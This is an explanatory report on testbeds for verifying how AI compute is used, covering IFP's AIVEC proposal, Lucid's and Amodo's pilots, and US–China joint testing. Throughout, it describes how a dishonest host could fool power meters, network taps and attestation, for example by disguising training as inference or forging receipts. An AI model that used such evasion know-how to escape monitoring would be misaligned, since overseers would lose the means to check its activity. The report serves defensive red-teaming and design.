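AIVEC would also run prize competitions, led by CAISI and funded largely by philanthropists. A 2010 federal law already allows the head of an agency to offer a prize, have a private nonprofit administer it and accept private money for the winnings. The agency head may not favour a donor in return.

For the simpler competitions, the organisers would publish a precise problem and pay whoever solved it. They would provide no hardware or advance funding, so they would not have to select entrants. IFP suggests starting with two problems: recognising a workload from its power use and similar readings when the host is trying to disguise it, and reducing the overhead of cryptographic proofs.

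IFP's precedent is ZPrize, a series of industry-funded competitions to speed up zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. ZPrize paid out over $4 million, and all the entries are open source. Average speed improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category saw gains of up to 150 times. An 11.3-fold improvement would cut the overhead of the FlashProve prototype from about 72 times ordinary serving to about 6.4 times, so a host that proved one reply in a hundred would need roughly 6 per cent more accelerators instead of 70 per cent. A 2.3-fold improvement would cut the overhead only to about 31 times. FlashProve may already use some of the techniques that ZPrize rewarded, so the remaining gains could be smaller.

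ZPrize entrants competed on speed, which is much easier to measure than resistance to tampering. A power meter might detect every evasion method the organisers had thought of but fail against a new one. For such problems, IFP wants a contest that gives other people a financial incentive to find new evasion methods.

### The adversarial grand challenge

AIVEC would begin by asking AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might one day want. It would then invite applications from national AI institutes (such as CAISI and its British counterpart), AI companies and other teams. Each team would submit a design for a verification system, and a panel of judges and experts would review the design on paper for ways to defeat it. IFP thinks this stage could expose weaknesses that a practical attack probably would not, such as an employee who could be blackmailed or a back door in the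 hardware.

Each successful team would receive a research budget and full control of a small cluster, for example one drawing less than a megawatt. The team would have to run real AI work on it, whether training, reinforcement learning or inference. The organisers would then take the teams through a series of mock agreements. One might permit only inference, another might ban the use of a particular set of model weights or close variations on them, and a third might require every team to apply a certain safety measure. Teams could install any verification equipment they liked on their own clusters, and on another team's cluster if both teams agreed.

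The organisers would offer prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken it. Suppose two teams agree to run only inference, and each fits power meters and network taps to the other's machines. One team trains a small model at night and adds dummy work to smooth out its power use. It wins a prize if the other team never finds out, but the other team wins if it can show the judges what happened. The designers could use either result to decide what to fix before the next round. IFP says that Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea.

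A contest between clusters at the upper size limit would be very expensive. If an eight-accelerator server draws about 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent, a megawatt supports roughly 75 servers, or 600 accelerators. At $300,000 a server, that is $22.5 million a team, or $90 million for four teams. With eight servers each, the hardware for four teams would cost $9.6 million. The shared testbeds could eventually serve as some of these clusters, but other researchers would have to wait during a round because each team needs sole control of its machines.

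The prizes would need careful design too. If preparing to cheat costs a team k dollars, and the team expects to get caught with probability p, then a prize of c dollars makes cheating worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × c > k.

If a team risks $200,000 (k) on an attempt, the prize must exceed $400,000 when the chance of getting caught is one half, and $2 million when it is nine in ten. As the tools improve, the organisers therefore have to pay more to keep people attacking them. If they pay too little, a round without any successful cheating might mean only that nobody tried. Giving teams research budgets in advance helps, because it lowers the amount they risk.

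IFP's outline also leaves room for collusion. Two teams could agree that one will cheat and the other will catch it, and share the winnings. The outline has no prize for correctly clearing an honest team and no penalty for a false accusation, although the false-alarm rate is one of the main things a testbed should measure. The requirement for proof would discourage careless accusations, but the organisers would learn more if they also scored every false alarm. These problems don't undermine the basic idea, because IFP presents the contest as an improvement on development without quick attacks and corrections, and says that it could not match a leading intelligence service.

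### Why involve the government?

IFP accepts that philanthropists could set up AIVEC without government involvement, but thinks a government role will probably be crucial. Leading AI companies may not cooperate closely on verification unless the government leads. Officials can say which limits an international agreement would need to verify. IFP also expects government participation from the start to increase confidence that the technology is viable.

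The argument about company cooperation has some support. Experts cited in Fortune (2026) said AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would bind them all at once, because none could credibly slow down alone. CAISI already works with several companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let government evaluators assess models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with some safeguards removed. Sharing these models takes considerable trust, but it is different from handing over servers for researchers to dismantle.

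Money is a weaker reason for involving the government. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. That is three times the sample budget above, so a private funder could afford a modest testbed now. Private funding for a larger programme would be less secure. Stan writes that the next $40 billion a year of such giving depends on two stock-market listings, so the testers' funding would depend on the financial success of companies whose hardware they hope to check.

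#### Speed against foreign confidence

IFP concedes in a footnote that US involvement might make foreign governments trust the technology less. It says other governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it judges the need so urgent that starting quickly matters more than international support.

The urgency is also a reason not to wait for the government. A foundation can rent a building and hire engineers without a budget vote or a federal contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* warned that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts "perpetually behind the curve". If speed matters most, philanthropists could open a small testbed first and bring CAISI in as it took shape. IFP's preference for early government leadership makes sense mainly if companies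 would refuse to donate hardware without it.

How much a quick start would reduce foreign confidence depends on what the testbed produces. If AIVEC published a design for a memory wipe, the test software, and a measurement of how much memory the wipe misses, a Chinese laboratory with the same type of server could repeat the test without trusting anyone in Washington. It could also repeat a published attack that defeats a power meter. At this stage designs are easy to change, and a US-led programme would lose little by moving fast.

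The consortium would sacrifice much more if it kept its attack methods secret or treated one country's finished devices as the standard. A rival would then wonder whether the Americans had found a flaw and left it in. Inviting foreign experts after the devices were finished would help less, because they could inspect the design but not easily change it. IFP's decision to put speed first is therefore reasonable for prototypes but poorly justified for treaty equipment. The consortium could reduce these later problems by publishing its designs and test data from the beginning and asking other governments what they would need to check.

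IFP recommends some of that consultation elsewhere in the same report. It wants the United States and China to discuss which verification technologies they would use and in what circumstances, and national AI institutes to collaborate on technical capacity. Neither step would have to delay the first testbed. The case for starting quickly is even stronger where American companies only want to verify one another's conduct, because foreign confidence hardly matters there.

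### DARPA, NSF and a rival design

IFP doesn't want the work to depend entirely on AIVEC, so it also proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, pay for complete prototypes that let AI companies make verifiable claims about their computing while protecting their secrets. As a precedent, IFP cites Project Vela, which DARPA ran to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, would support the underlying science.

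The NSF money could come through X-Labs, an initiative for technical problems that university and industry laboratories can't easily solve. The NSF has already allocated it $1.5 billion over ten years, so IFP says Congress would not have to approve new funds. IFP also says the NSF should not spend its limited money on these programmes if private donors fund them instead. Startups could apply for small-business research grants once their products had some commercial prospect.

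IFP defends the overlap by arguing that the need for usable prototypes justifies several attempts at once. AIVEC could more easily draw on industry's money and expertise, DARPA has expertise in national security, and the NSF has links across many scientific fields. But the arrangement could also produce three sets of machines and three incompatible test procedures. Shared specifications would reduce that risk if DARPA and the NSF required their researchers to follow them.

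The Federation of American Scientists memo, which predates IFP's report, proposes that the same agencies, DARPA and the NSF, jointly lead a single consortium for research on AI reliability and security, including the security of AI hardware. The government would pay for staff and set the direction, companies would provide access to models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would provide researchers and facilities. The memo is more specific than IFP's report about what companies would get in return: government-funded work on their own deployment problems, early access to results, and full rights to commercialize them.

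Such terms might attract more companies, but they would suit a verification testbed less well. A rival government is unlikely to accept a network tap whose design partly belongs to the company under inspection, unless it can examine the full design. AIVEC has an advantage over the earlier plan because it emphasizes physical hardware that researchers can alter, while computing credits buy time on someone else's machines.

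### Where the proposal stands

AIVEC still appears to be only a proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave it an early welcome in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake, and argued that proposals like IFP's would supply some of the missing pedals and instruments. He did not offer money or hardware in that issue.

The closest existing public-private body is the AI Consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. NIST has reorganised it into six task groups to develop a "new measurement science" for AI. One group works on "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", where verification has its usual engineering meaning of checking that a system meets its specification. Expanding this consortium might be quicker than founding a new one, but its members would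 be taking on very different work.

The same ambiguity appears in the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, two months before IFP's report. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the bill would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to oversee the most powerful models for catastrophic risk. That would give CAISI a larger role in outside scrutiny of AI models, but not of how chips are used.

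FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, the Department of Energy's shared testbed for attacking AI systems, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities, vendors and researchers upload models, attack them and compare how well they hold up. Mjölnir is a precedent for letting many organisations use one facility and measuring their systems in the same way. Its users submit software, however, so its managers do not have to replace a server after each successful attack.

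Companies have also shown that they will give computing on a large scale when governments ask. On 8 October, technology companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a federal science programme (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists eleven donors, including Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. The sample testbed would cost about half of one per cent of the total. The same month, Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years to study the safety of AI agents (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

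These pledges make IFP's hope of donated hardware more plausible, but they are for other purposes and largely in the wrong form. Nvidia will deliver its British gift through cloud companies, and Amazon's contribution to the American programme includes up to $50 million in cloud credits. Credits would help with recomputation experiments that need only ordinary server access. For most of the other work, AIVEC would have to ask for machines it could own, or for a contract that let researchers alter and damage the donor's machines.

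## The case for independent attack on equipment in a working cluster

Engineers on a prototyping testbed mostly test individual parts, usually ones they designed themselves. A cheating host would face a complete system in a building it controls. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* therefore argues for installing a whole system in a data centre that is doing real work and paying a competent outside team to defeat it. Lucid expects this separation of builders from attackers to be one of its main contributions, ahead of any single device.

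A power meter can pass every bench test and still give no protection if the host can replace the chip that stores its firmware, and a network monitor is useless if a technician runs a second cable around it. The people who designed these devices may never think to try such attacks.

Bench results also rest on assumptions that the builders chose. In the memory-wipe test that samdorey describes, recalculating a missing value would take a cheat only about 1.6 times the time limit. That figure is based on the assumption that the server's main processor does all the work. The engineers filled the processor's memory using a function that suits the processor, and expected this to stop a cheat from using the much more powerful accelerators beside it. An independent team would probably attack that assumption first, by writing the fastest version of the function it could to run on the accelerators.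 The true margin may be wider, because the engineers assumed a generous time limit. If the limit were a tenth as long, the recalculation would take about 16 times the limit.

Attacking a complete system can expose problems that a review on paper can't, such as a technician's wiring mistake or ordinary jobs that trigger constant alarms. But it is an expensive way to find flaws that an expert could spot in the drawings, so it makes sense to review the design first, as IFP would in its grand challenge.

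### Lucid's European testbed

Lucid's host is a government-funded research institute in Europe that the announcement does not name. The institute runs clusters for domestic users and has agreed to let verification equipment sit in the path of those users' live work. In the first configuration, Lucid is adding equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the computing takes place, how the host uses it, and which AI model is loaded.

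The first piece of evidence concerns a plug-in control card built around a reprogrammable chip. The card starts before the server, checks the firmware of the other components and gives the server a cryptographic identity. An auditor can check the server's physical location against that identity. The card also signs the server's power readings so nobody can alter them later without detection.

Once the server is running, trusted execution environments in the main processors and the accelerators report which software and model they have loaded. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper restrict what passes in and out. They record measurements of the traffic, but the system never copies or keeps its full contents.

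All these signals go to another computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the Assurance Node. The host gives the node a signed job manifest declaring what each job is. The node compares the manifest with the signals, applies the rules the parties have agreed, and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a host that deleted or rewrote an old receipt would break the chain. The inspector can learn whether the declared jobs followed the rules without seeing the model's weights or the users' data.

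Suppose the manifest for one night lists all 16 accelerators as serving an approved model, but the host is secretly training a small model on two of them. To get a clean receipt, the host would have to forge the software reports from those two accelerators and keep the power readings close to what the declared job would produce. Lucid calls this defence in depth and says the system does not depend on a single root of trust.

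How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent checks each missed a given cheat one time in ten, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But the same control card establishes the server's identity and signs its power readings. An attacker who took over the card could falsify both, and one who took over the Assurance Node might not need to compromise the card. These two devices deserve a large share of the independent attackers' time.

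#### Who attacks, and on what terms

The institute has technical authority over the attack. It writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Lucid then repairs what the attackers break. Before testing begins, the two organisations agree on how to publish the results, and Lucid has committed to releasing them even if its system fails.

The attackers will try to load false firmware through a chip's debugging port or by replacing the memory chip that stores the firmware. They will also try to forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes, flood the network, exploit side channels and physically tamper with the equipment.

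This arrangement keeps a builder from preparing only for the planned attacks and leaving other weaknesses unfixed. The institute also controls the building and the cluster, so its attackers can have much the same physical access as a dishonest host. Lucid still has some influence because it designed the system and proposed the claims that the attackers will try to falsify. It has invited AI companies, governments and security researchers to suggest more urgent claims to test.

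The announcement does not say how many people will attack the system, for how long or with what budget. Without those figures, a failed attack would be hard to interpret. As a rough model, suppose that a particular flaw takes a skilled attacker m weeks to find on average, and that the chance of finding it is the same every week. A team that spends w person-weeks on the search will miss the flaw with probability

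P(miss) = e^(−w/m).

If m is 20, four people working for five weeks would miss the flaw 37 per cent of the time. They would need about 60 person-weeks to reduce that to 5 per cent. An intelligence service that put 20 people on the problem for a year would almost certainly find it. Real attackers don't search at a constant rate, and some flaws require equipment or knowledge that a small team will never have. But the model shows why the institute should publish how much effort the team spent along with what it found.

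An attacker in a live cluster could also ruin another researcher's job by flooding the network or corrupting a server's firmware, so the operator may forbid some attacks or confine them to quiet hours. Lucid's first configuration would then have survived only the attacks that were safe for other users' jobs. The institute could avoid much of this problem by keeping a spare server for the destructive tests and using the live ones to measure false alarms and slowdown.

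Attackers have no standard method to follow. The programme for FAR.AI's May meeting, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), listed as an open question which benchmarks and red-teaming frameworks the field needs. Lucid promises to publish the method its attackers use. Other teams could reuse that method on different equipment, so it may be more useful than one prototype's score.

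### How hard are the acceptance targets?

Lucid has given itself 18 months to use power readings to estimate the amount of computing to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks, detect an unauthorised change in the accelerators' location, detect network traffic above an approved limit, and fix every vulnerability rated High or Critical that the tests uncover.

#### Computing estimated from power

The 10 per cent target could be easy or very hard to meet, depending on the jobs in the benchmark. If Lucid calibrates its estimator on a few familiar jobs and tests it on similar ones, a pass would not be surprising. Unfamiliar jobs are harder to estimate because the same chip can do very different amounts of arithmetic at similar power.

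Figures from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, give an idea of the possible error. They put the best large training runs on H100s at about 35 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak when the software uses 8-bit numbers, and 40 per cent when it uses 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the 8-bit run performs

(0.35 × 2) / 0.40 = 1.75

times as many operations a second. If the two runs drew the same power, an estimator that wrongly assumed 16-bit numbers would report 43 per cent too little computing. The manifest could state the number format, but a host that wanted to hide some computing would have a reason to state it falsely.

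The position of the meter also matters, because a meter on the whole server would measure a good deal of power not used for AI arithmetic. A host could vary that power, for example by changing the fan speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 1,500 watts per accelerator, although the accelerator itself is rated at 700 watts. The rest supplies other parts of the servers and the network.

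A result within 10 per cent on honest jobs would be a useful engineering achievement, but it would be evidence about verification only if the estimate stayed that accurate while attackers tried to distort it. Lucid includes power fraud in the attack plan but sets the numerical target only against benchmarks. Even if the estimate held up under attack, an error of 10 per cent, which is 1.6 accelerators on this testbed, would be 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000.

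#### Location, traffic and vulnerabilities

The location target would be easy to meet if the test only involved unplugging a server and driving it away, because the server would stop reporting and an auditor would find an empty space in the rack. A harder test would move only the accelerators, leave the control card in place, and relay its queries to them over a network. The attackers could also try answering with a copied key. Lucid does not treat this problem as solved. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a research training programme's page on the company's projects, lists the failure modes of Lucid's location proofs among its topics for new researchers, along with which guarantees hold under real network conditions.

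Taken literally, detecting traffic above a limit is the easiest of the four targets, because ordinary network equipment already counts the data that passes through it. But if the limit is too high, a host can send out a whole model without exceeding it. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights could leave in just under two hours. A count also doesn't reveal hidden data, which can pass even through a tapped link, as nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The harder test is whether the attackers can bypass the network card altogether, or send useful amounts of data while the count stays low.

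How hard the vulnerability target is to meet depends on the attackers. If they find nothing serious, Lucid meets it without fixing anything. Good attackers could make it the hardest target of all, because Lucid can patch its own firmware but not a flaw in an NVIDIA chip. Some weaknesses may also never receive a severity rating, such as an auditor checking the serial number on the case but not the board inside.

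None of the four targets limits false alarms or the slowdown of the cluster's ordinary work. Lucid does want to learn what each combination of devices costs, and the live jobs give it a good chance to measure false alarms and slowdown. It should set limits for both before testing starts.

Lucid Computing warns that sixteen accelerators are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices on the cables and proving that people installed them correctly. The system can't detect undeclared compute, and it will limit and measure side channels without eliminating them. Lucid concludes that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

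### Amodo's recomputation pilot and status report

Lucid's first configuration will leave recomputation largely untested. Recomputation needs a trustworthy record of the traffic itself, such as the hashes described earlier, but Lucid's network devices record measurements of the traffic. Lucid says it plans to develop a recomputation system that its partners can attack in their own clusters.

Amodo has started with recomputation, piloting network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Unlike Lucid's system, the pilot does not rely on reports from the host's chips. It covers inference, where the published tests of DiFR are strongest. Re-running the work on the same type of chip should keep harmless variation low.

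The pilot lacks an independent attacker. In August 2026, the head of Amodo, who writes as tomsmilton, asked the British government for one in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. He says the pilot is in Sheffield and proposes an outside review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. More ambitiously, AISI could try to disguise training as inference and see whether the pilot detects it. He says the work would need no government funding for outside groups and could produce the first public paper on such a scheme with any government collaborator.

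That proposal covers the AI part of the system better than the hardware. AISI staff could write a training program that resembles inference, but splicing a fibre or altering a tap takes other skills. tomsmilton accepts this, and says that red-teaming will require nation-state-level experience of attack and defence. He suggests drawing on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Amodo also publishes a report called the Verification SitRep, which grades the field's progress towards checking workloads by recomputation. According to Lucid Computing, it finds that the algorithms have advanced a long way, while almost everything needed to turn them into an installed system has not. Four parts are "not on track":

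- the security of the servers that re-run the work
- the reporting of results
- assurance that engineers have installed the taps correctly
- physical security and audits

Red-teaming of recomputation has not started at all.

These gaps could undermine even a perfect algorithm. If the host can tamper with the recomputation server, it can make a false reply match. If a tap is missing from one cable, the inspector will sample correctly but from an incomplete record. An audit has to show that the equipment is still in place a month after the installers leave.

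Amodo has a commercial interest in these grades because it builds the missing equipment, and Lucid quotes them to justify its own testbed. The two companies also publicise each other's work, so neither can independently check the other. However, Baker and colleagues independently gave a similar warning a year earlier, and the published studies of recomputation have mostly tested arithmetic and software. Someone who distrusts Amodo's exact grades can still accept that installation and physical security are behind.

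Some of that work does not need expensive accelerators. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they find. The site has no fast training network and Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips, so researchers could not measure the power signature of a large training run there. But a team could practise installing taps, inspect the cable paths, and then ask another team to bypass a device between two audits. A few such trials would produce numbers to accompany the SitRep's grade for installation.

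Enough skilled attackers may be harder to find than a place for them to work. tomsmilton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, and that total spending on the technical work has been below £15 million. He concedes that he is "talking our own book", and a low estimate helps his case that Britain could take the lead with £10 million. IFP's higher figure of barely 50 may include people who are not engineers or who work part time. Even so, a field this small can't easily supply both the people to build the equipment and an independent team to attack it. The attackers will mostly have to come from hardware security and government cyber agencies, and they will need time to learn how AI workloads behave.

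### Outside assessments and results so far

No one appears to have published an independent assessment of either company's complete system by December 2026, and neither company appears to have reported the outcome of an outside attack. Amodo has measured memory wiping, but its own engineers took the measurements on their own equipment.

*AViD Workshop 2026* warns that trusted execution environments usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Each of Lucid's servers has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so researchers can use the testbed to study physical attacks but not the problem of model size. The workshop report also says that reports generated inside a data centre would probably not be enough on their own if a hostile state controlled the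 building. Measurements from outside the machines may be harder to manipulate in some ways, though they are noisier and less detailed.

This is a serious concern for Lucid's design because the control card, the attestation reports and the Assurance Node are all inside the cluster. The institute could add its own power meter to the electricity supply and compare its readings with the signed ones. If the two disagreed during an attack, that would show what the external meter contributes. If an attacker could fool both, Lucid would learn of a weakness that testing either meter alone would have missed.

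The 18 months probably end around early 2028 if they began in the second half of 2026. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid announced that it was starting the project and still lists the control card and network card among the prototypes it promises to deliver by the end. Building them could easily take most of the schedule and leave the attackers only the last few weeks. Lucid plans to work in cycles that each end with a published attack. It could protect the attackers' time by submitting the control card to a first cycle before the rest of the system is ready.

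## The case for a testbed that rival states trust jointly

A European research institute that attacks Lucid's equipment and publishes what it finds could convince a European regulator that the equipment works. It would do much less to convince the Chinese government, which had no say in choosing the attackers and can't know what they left out of their report. Supporters of a jointly trusted testbed conclude that if the United States and China may one day rely on a network tap or a power meter, both countries should help develop it and try to break it. They could do this at one shared site, at matching sites in the two countries, or in a third country.

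Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an American-built tap contains a flaw that Washington knows about and wants to keep. If American testers announce that they found no flaw, the officials have no reason to change their minds, because they would expect the same announcement either way. Now suppose a Chinese team that would find such a flaw nine times in ten attacks the tap and finds nothing. The chance that the flaw exists falls to

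(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

American officials could reason the same way about a Chinese-built meter. Each side therefore needs its own attackers and copies of the equipment, but the two teams may not need to share a building.

The main reason for the teams to work side by side is that a team working separately might find a flaw and keep it secret. Each country would be both host and inspector, so a flaw in the tap would help it cheat but also let the other country cheat. A government that valued its own chance to cheat more than it feared the other side's would keep the flaw secret. Hiding a discovery is harder when both teams watch every attack, though either could still hold back its best methods.

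### What Chinese and Western researchers propose

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation that works with Chinese scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments, and how they could turn broad goals into claims that an inspector can check. They also discuss how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification tools. They caution that the tools vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

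The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Oversight presumably relies on people and institutions that examine records and question staff. Proof-based methods would include cryptographic evidence like FlashProve's, and infrastructure-based methods, equipment in or around the data centre such as taps, meters and secure chips. Recomputation needs both proof-based and infrastructure-based evidence.

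A joint testbed matters most for the infrastructure. Inspectors can rehearse interviews and record checks without any accelerators. An article in Lawfare suggests cryptographic methods for a US–China treaty, and Chinese mathematicians can check those from published papers. But checking whether a particular tap matches its published design requires access to the tap itself.

An earlier paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), concluded that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for joint research. The two papers are not fully independent, since Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

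Some Chinese academics want much the same thing. Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that verifiable safety should be a shared scientific effort, with checks that don't expose a model's weights or trade secrets. According to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks that the harder each side pursues security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

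Chinese officials have been less specific. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. These statements leave open whether Beijing would accept taps or meters in Chinese data centres, and who would have to build them.

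### One site, two sites or a neutral host

| Arrangement | Who supplies the chips | Who can inspect them | What each side learns about the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint site | Either government or both, with their companies | Both teams, usually together and under agreed rules | How the other team attacks, and how skilled it is |
| Twin sites with exchanged equipment | Each country equips its own site; they swap taps, meters and other devices | Each team can take apart whatever it owns or receives, in private | The other's device designs, and any results it chooses to share |
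| Neutral host | The host country, probably from American manufacturers | Visiting teams and the host's own staff | Whatever the agreed rules allow; the host learns about both |

A joint site would produce the most convincing results, but it would also require the most from the two governments. Skilled attackers often come from intelligence and cyber agencies, which would not want a rival to watch them work. So a joint site would probably attract university researchers, whose failure to break a device would be weaker evidence that it is secure.

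With twin sites, each side could use its best attackers without revealing their methods. Two copies of the modest testbed budgeted earlier would cost about $23 million over three years. China could also equip its site with Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, which an agreement would have to cover. The main published tests of recomputation used only NVIDIA chips, so the false-alarm rates they found may not hold on Huawei's.

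The two sites would have to guard against doctored equipment. Suppose China sends 20 taps, and the American team picks ten at random to take apart and installs the other ten. The Americans would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the altered tap if China had altered one, and about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one if it had altered three. This works only if dismantling a device reveals the alteration, which is a fair assumption for a simple glass splitter but a poor one for a processor, where a change made during manufacture can be nearly invisible.

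In 2024, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, suggested a related idea, a trusted compute cluster where different parties could check claims about AI models and accept the results. The same machines can't serve as both a trusted cluster and a testbed at once, because the cluster's users must believe that nobody has altered it, and researchers use a testbed to alter things. But the parties could first attack copies of the cluster's servers on a testbed, which would give them better grounds for trusting the originals.

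### Britain as a home for the work

tomsmilton wants the British government to go well beyond reviewing Amodo's pilot. He proposes a verification team inside AISI that would fund British research groups, ask AI companies which projects they most need, and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. Data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones could host the experiments, as could national research computers such as Isambard. He would like international experiments to take place in 2027, and wants verification to be a central topic at that year's AI summit in Geneva.

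His case rests partly on history. In 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information. He also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear monitoring methods together. In 2023 Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

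The rest of his argument is about Britain's national interest. The country doesn't train leading models or control a vital part of the chip supply chain, so he thinks it needs another source of influence. Its weakness in AI might even support its claim to be an honest host, because fewer British companies would gain from a rigged test.

Britain would still struggle to present itself as neutral. tomsmilton notes that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. That access is good evidence of AISI's competence, but also of how closely it works with American companies. In November, Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories promised to work together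 to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese spokesperson said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

Singapore, another plausible host, signed as well. Switzerland did not, which might make it more acceptable to Beijing if the Swiss government were interested. Britain seems better suited to testing equipment with allies and companies, much as it developed warhead inspection equipment with Norway. China might take part in British experiments if it could bring its own people to attack the devices and take some of the devices home, in which case it would matter much less whether Britain is neutral.

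### Suspicion, export controls and delay

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the United States for exported chips to carry location tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors.

The dispute matters for a testbed because some verification tools would also help Washington enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods for checking where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce most of these methods in about a year, and add that they could help to monitor future international agreements. A Chinese official might see this overlap as a reason to reject the methods, since equipment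 installed for a treaty could later help to enforce an embargo. A joint programme would do better to start with tools with little use in export enforcement, such as memory wipes and passive fibre splitters.

Some designs, including the tap by Cankaya and colleagues and the wider system that Cankaya describes, also avoid the question of whose chips to trust. If they work, they address Chinese suspicion reasonably well for recomputation, but they don't help with attestation, where the evidence comes from the suspect chip.

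Export controls limit which machines a joint programme could use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States licenses some sales of advanced chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200. A Chinese twin site could therefore use the same type of chip as Amodo's pilot if Washington approved the sale. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. Older chips would suffice for much of the early work, since a team can test a tap or practise an installation without the latest accelerator.

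A neutral host could have more difficulty obtaining advanced chips than China itself. HeadTopics describes a US rule, announced on 16 November, that requires licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries, and an export official might view a visiting Chinese research team in much the same way. US-headquartered companies are exempt, so one of them could equip the site more easily, but an American company would then own the hardware.

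Joint work is also slow. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The talks have produced three reports on AI terminology, along with project reports from each side. Engineers who share a test plan may move faster than policy experts trying to agree on definitions, but they would still need permission to travel, ship equipment and publish.

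An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on its own track, because binding agreements are probably not possible at present. This approach also favors twin sites, because each government could open its own without waiting for the other. They could then exchange a test procedure, and later some devices. If the exchange never happened, each would still have a useful national testbed.

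### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to VOA, the channel was not yet operating by mid-November, and the two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

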